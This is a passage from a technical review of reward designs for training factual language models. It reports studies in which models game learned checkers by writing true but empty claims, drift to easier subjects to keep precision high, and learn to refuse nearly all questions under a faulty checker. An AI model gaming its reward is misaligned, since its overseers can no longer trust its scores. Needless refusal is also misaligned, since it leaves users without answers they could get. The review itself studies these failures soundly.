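A step reward trains the model to write steps the checker accepts, even when the checker is wrong. Nie and colleagues had people check HHEM-2.1's judgments on 200 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. If these figures refer to detecting unsupported sentences, about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was actually supported, and it missed about one in six unsupported ones.

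The same checker would do worse on a more accurate model. If 30% of the sentences in that sample were unsupported, the figures imply that the checker wrongly flags about 6% of supported sentences. At that rate, if only 5% of a model's sentences were unsupported, more than half of the checker's flags would be mistakes, and training would punish more true sentences than false ones.

Training can help or hurt depending on the checker. Qwen3-1.7B gave supported answers 90.1% of the time without training and 91.5% after training with HHEM-2.1 as the checker, but 83.4% when Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead. Combining several checkers might help, but Pham and colleagues found that three model judges all agreed on only 79.2% of steps.

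*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that models can game a learned checker, as they did in FaithRL by writing true but empty sentences. It proposes using programs as checkers instead. This can work for code, but programs can check few of the factual statements in ordinary prose.

Agreement between rollouts has a different weakness, because a model may repeat the same false belief every time. Giving more weight to rollouts that reach the right final answer solves only part of this problem. Suppose those rollouts get a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.2. One rollout says that Brazil hosted the tournament, five of the other seven agree, and two correctly name Uruguay. If only those two reach the right final answer, the total for "Brazil" is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the method favors the true claim. But if all seven reach it, the total is 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = +2.4, and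 the method favors the false one. The method therefore protects least against false statements that don't affect the final answer, which an outcome reward also fails to discourage.

### What the checking costs

FSPO and FaithRL need a suitable passage for every training question. KnowRL needs a match in Wikipedia, and its developers discarded questions without one. SSC-GRPO avoids this requirement, but comparing rollouts made each training step 43% to 46% slower than with GRPO.

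Checking doesn't always make training slower overall. For Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL took 29.3 GPU-hours and plain GRPO took 35.6, because the FaithRL model generated only about an eighth as many tokens. Checking the trace as well as the answer added little in long answers, so whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the task.

### Claims that the model takes back

In trace C, the model says that Brazil hosted the tournament, then corrects itself. FSPO would make the first statement less likely and the correction more likely. One argument for this is that models memorise false statements from rewarded rollouts about equally well whether or not they retract them.

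A model may need to propose several candidates before it recognises the right one, so penalising every wrong candidate could teach it to commit to its first guess. FSPO limits this risk by scoring sentences such as "Wait" as neutral, but a plain false statement still counts against the model even if the next sentence retracts it. FaithRL cuts the trace before the correction, so the new continuation may avoid the mistake without showing how to recover from it. However, the original rollout stays in the group, and its correction can still earn a reward.

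A compromise would be to give retracted statements an advantage of zero, so that training neither reinforces nor punishes them. None of the five methods does this, but Han and colleagues achieved a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning by masking wrong first attempts.

### Pressure on written reasoning

Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding each step is safer than rewarding only the outcome because it directly encourages reasoning that people endorse. But rewarding written reasoning can also make it a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer, even as its scores improve.

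## Is it enough to check the answer and leave the reasoning alone?

There are several arguments for rewarding only the answer. Such a reward puts no direct pressure on the trace. Users act mainly on the answer, which also takes less work to check than a long trace. And the step rewards in the previous section did little to improve the accuracy of answers.

Much of the harm from outcome rewards may come from scoring answers badly. A reward of 1 or 0 gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and it cannot grade an answer several paragraphs long. In several experiments, better scoring made factual answers much more reliable, but none of these experiments counted the false statements in the reasoning traces.

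### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Long answers such as biographies have no single reference answer, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, score them with an automatic checker, VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a program searches Google for evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, its precision is F / T. The original checker took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

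They first tested existing models on six sets of factual questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, but R1 made fewer than V3, so R1's lower precision was not the result of giving more detail.

Rewarding precision alone is risky. An answer with a single correct claim has the same perfect precision as one with fifty correct claims and no errors, and it is much easier to write. A model can also keep its precision high by moving to a subject it knows better. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

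The full reward therefore has three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim counting for less than the one before. B is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format gets −1. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, its first term is 30/41, or 0.73. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much to the reward as replacing four unsupported claims with supported ones.

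Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of its own responses, then applied GRPO with different weights. The table shows averages over the six sets. The last column shows the results of GPT-4o's comparison of each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
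| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main result comes from the model trained for precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

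Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers either, although it made them less relevant. The added 1 in the formula may explain why they did not get shorter. A single correct claim scores 1/2, while 49 correct claims score 49/50, so the precision term already favours longer answers. The fine-tuning stage had no such incentive, and it cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

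Reinforcement learning mattered more for usefulness than for precision. Training instead on fixed pairs of better and worse responses reached 67.8% precision, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. No people checked the results, and VeriScore produced both the reward and the final scores, although it used different language models for each. Both the reward and the tests covered only the answers.

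### Checking the trace as well

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether checking the trace improves long answers. They used GRPO with three versions of the reward:

- The judge checked only the answer.
- The judge split the whole trace into claims and checked each one.
- The model summarised its reasoning after finishing the trace, and the judge checked the summary.

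The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared claims with a document that came with the question or with search results that the model could not see. An answer scored 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content.

Checking the whole trace helped on FACTS Grounding, where answers must follow a supplied document, but hurt on LongFact, where the model answers from memory. Checking only the answer worked well on LongFact but brought little gain on the other tests. Wang and colleagues concluded that direct checks of the trace bring negligible gains for long answers relative to the resources they require. They continued with only the methods that needed fewer resources, and the results are below. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with no false claims, followed by the average number of claims per answer. FActScore tests biographies written from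 memory.

| Model | Reward | FACTS Grounding | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | Before training | 35.0 / 14.2 | 1.0 / 19.7 | 32.0 / 23.3 |
| | Answer only | 82.3 / 6.2 | 21.2 / 9.6 | 43.0 / 15.9 |
| | With summary | 79.4 / 5.4 | 10.0 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 47.1 / 8.5 | 5.0 / 16.6 | 38.0 / 22.6 |
| | Answer only | 82.4 / 4.5 | 44.0 / 5.2 | 74.7 / 11.2 |
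| | With summary | 79.4 / 4.2 | 44.2 / 8.0 | 73.0 / 14.7 |

Neither method is clearly better, especially since FActScore and LongFact had only 100 questions each. Both methods made answers much shorter. The scoring counts an answer with no claims as correct, and Qwen3-4B learned to decline about 30% of the FActScore questions, so refusals may account for most of its rise from 5% to 44%.

All of these measures describe answers, so the study did not measure how factual the traces were. It is evidence that checking traces is an unreliable way to improve long answers, but it cannot show whether the checks made the traces more accurate, as they did in FaithRL.

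The judge's scoring of traces may also have held the method back. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge treated tentative or corrected steps as final claims, which would penalise trace C in the football example for "Brazil". The all-or-nothing reward could also have made passing harder if it applied to the trace. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time, but a trace and answer with 50 claims in total pass only 8% of the time.

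### When a guess pays

Chen and colleagues' formula gives a precision score of 0 both to an answer with no claims and to one whose claims are all false. A model that has no information about a subject therefore doesn't lower its precision score by guessing instead of making no claims. The same problem occurs with short answers, where it is easier to analyse.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing who won the first World Cup. Under a reward of 1 or 0, the guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and abstaining is better. More generally, let a right answer earn 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer −w. A guess with probability p of being right pays if

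p > (a + w) / (1 + w).

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive makes hallucination persist. They prove that when answers are graded 1 or 0, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

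They propose to remedy this by stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9, the same as in the SimpleQA example at the start. For a threshold of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Stating the threshold lets a model adjust its caution to the task.

The ability to abstain is especially important for facts that no reasoning can derive, such as birthdays. According to the paper's theory, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A more careful trace can't supply a missing date, although it might help the model notice that it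 doesn't know. The paper's evidence is theory and a survey of benchmarks, and it includes no training experiment to test the incentive.

### Training with a neutral score for abstaining

In one such experiment, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that created SimpleQA) trained two chat models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention. The table shows average percentages over four factual tests without supplied documents. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

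| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Fine-tuning on reference answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| | Reward of 1 or −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| | Reward of 1 or −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
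| | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

A reward that treats abstentions as errors almost eliminated abstentions, as the arithmetic predicts. It also produced the most right answers, so it would rank first on a benchmark that counts only right answers. Atmakuru and Goyal's models similarly chose "None of the above" less often after training on false statements from rewarded rollouts.

GRPO's advantages show how the neutral score works. Suppose a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The rewards average −0.5, and the advantages are +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for the wrong ones and +0.71 for the abstentions. If the group instead has five right answers and one wrong one, the abstentions get −0.71. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a right answer discourages abstention, but under their formula this happens only if right answers outnumber wrong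 ones, which corresponds to the 50% threshold.

### The cost in unnecessary refusals

With the neutral score, Qwen answered 10.0% fewer of all the questions correctly than with the reward of 1 or −1, and Llama answered 5.7% fewer. Some of the lost correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but others were probably based on facts the models could recall. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG with supplied documents.

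| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. The next increase reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1 points. That might be worthwhile in medicine, but a user looking for trivia would probably prefer the reward of 0.

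An unreliable checker can make the model refuse almost everything. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and essentially none correctly. The program presumably rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording, which made answering riskier than refusing.

Training on written examples of refusal had a different side effect, making Llama abstain on many problems the original model could solve. The researchers took questions that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, set the answer to "I don't know", and fine-tuned Llama on these along with ordinary answers. It then abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, although the original had solved 83.0% of them. After training with the neutral score, Llama solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

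Even a small reward for abstaining can have a large effect on a model that rarely answers correctly. For short answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing earned more on average than refusing only if the chance of being right was above 10%. When they did not check the reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. Before training, only about 4% of its attempts had been right, so refusing usually had the higher expected reward. On TriviaQA, its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, and its wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%.

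This caution depended on the prompt. In another run, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. The study's high refusal scores also come from sets that contained only unanswerable questions, so they don't measure how often the model refused questions it could have answered.

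### Does the reasoning improve along with the answers?

Wei and colleagues had a language model score the quality of Llama's reasoning on CRAG. Training with only the answer reward raised the score from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding the reasoning score to the reward raised reasoning quality to 59.1%, but reduced the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers from 37.2 to 36.1 points. Two other ways of combining the rewards gave lower reasoning scores than the answer reward alone.

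Much of the increase may come from a change in the mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that rewarding answers improves reasoning. Before training, the reasoning behind right answers scored 92% on average, the reasoning behind wrong answers 12.1%, and abstentions 0%. If those averages had stayed the same and only the mix had changed, the overall score would still have risen to about 54.4%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase. The score also measures general quality, so it cannot replace a count of true statements.

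MARGO, by Wang and colleagues, who also compared Qwen3 with and without thinking, changes which rollouts are compared but does not score their reasoning. It puts six thinking and two direct rollouts for each question into one GRPO group. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, plus a tiny bonus for correct formatting.

Suppose three of the six thinking rollouts are right. If the thinking rollouts were grouped separately from the direct answers, the right ones would get +1 and the wrong ones −1. When they share a group with two direct answers that are both right, the right thinking rollouts get +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. If both direct answers are wrong, the right thinking rollouts get +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Training therefore penalizes wrong thinking rollouts most on questions the model can answer directly.

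The researchers trained on TriviaQA questions where one mode clearly did better than the other. With Qwen3-4B, MARGO averaged 25.5% accuracy over six factual tests, compared with 23.3% for ordinary GRPO on the same questions and 22.8% before training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29.6%, 27.9% and 27.6%. Much of the advantage over GRPO came from SimpleQA Verified, where MARGO scored about twice as high. Without that test, the advantage falls from 2.2 to 1.4 points for the smaller model and from 1.7 to 1.2 for the larger one.

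The choice of questions was essential, since training on randomly chosen TriviaQA questions left Qwen3-4B no more accurate on average than before. MARGO also gives an abstention the same −1 as a wrong answer, so it does not reward caution. Like other outcome rewards, it reinforces false statements in traces that reach the right answer.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

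wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

This is the share of questions a model guesses wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly. In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. It works out to about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, even though that model had the highest accuracy on the test.

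A model can have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives its rate of about 57%. A model with 40% right, 12% wrong and 48% abstentions would give just as many wrong answers but have a rate of 20%. The small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%, and a model that always abstained would score 0%.

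The rate can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Possible causes of such a change include a penalty for wrong answers during training, fine-tuning on examples of abstention, or pretraining that makes the model better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

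These figures can't show how any of the models learned to guess or abstain, because the models differ in size, data and effort settings as well as in their rewards, and the test records only their answers. A low rate could come from a well-designed answer reward, from checks on the trace, or from a general tendency to refuse.
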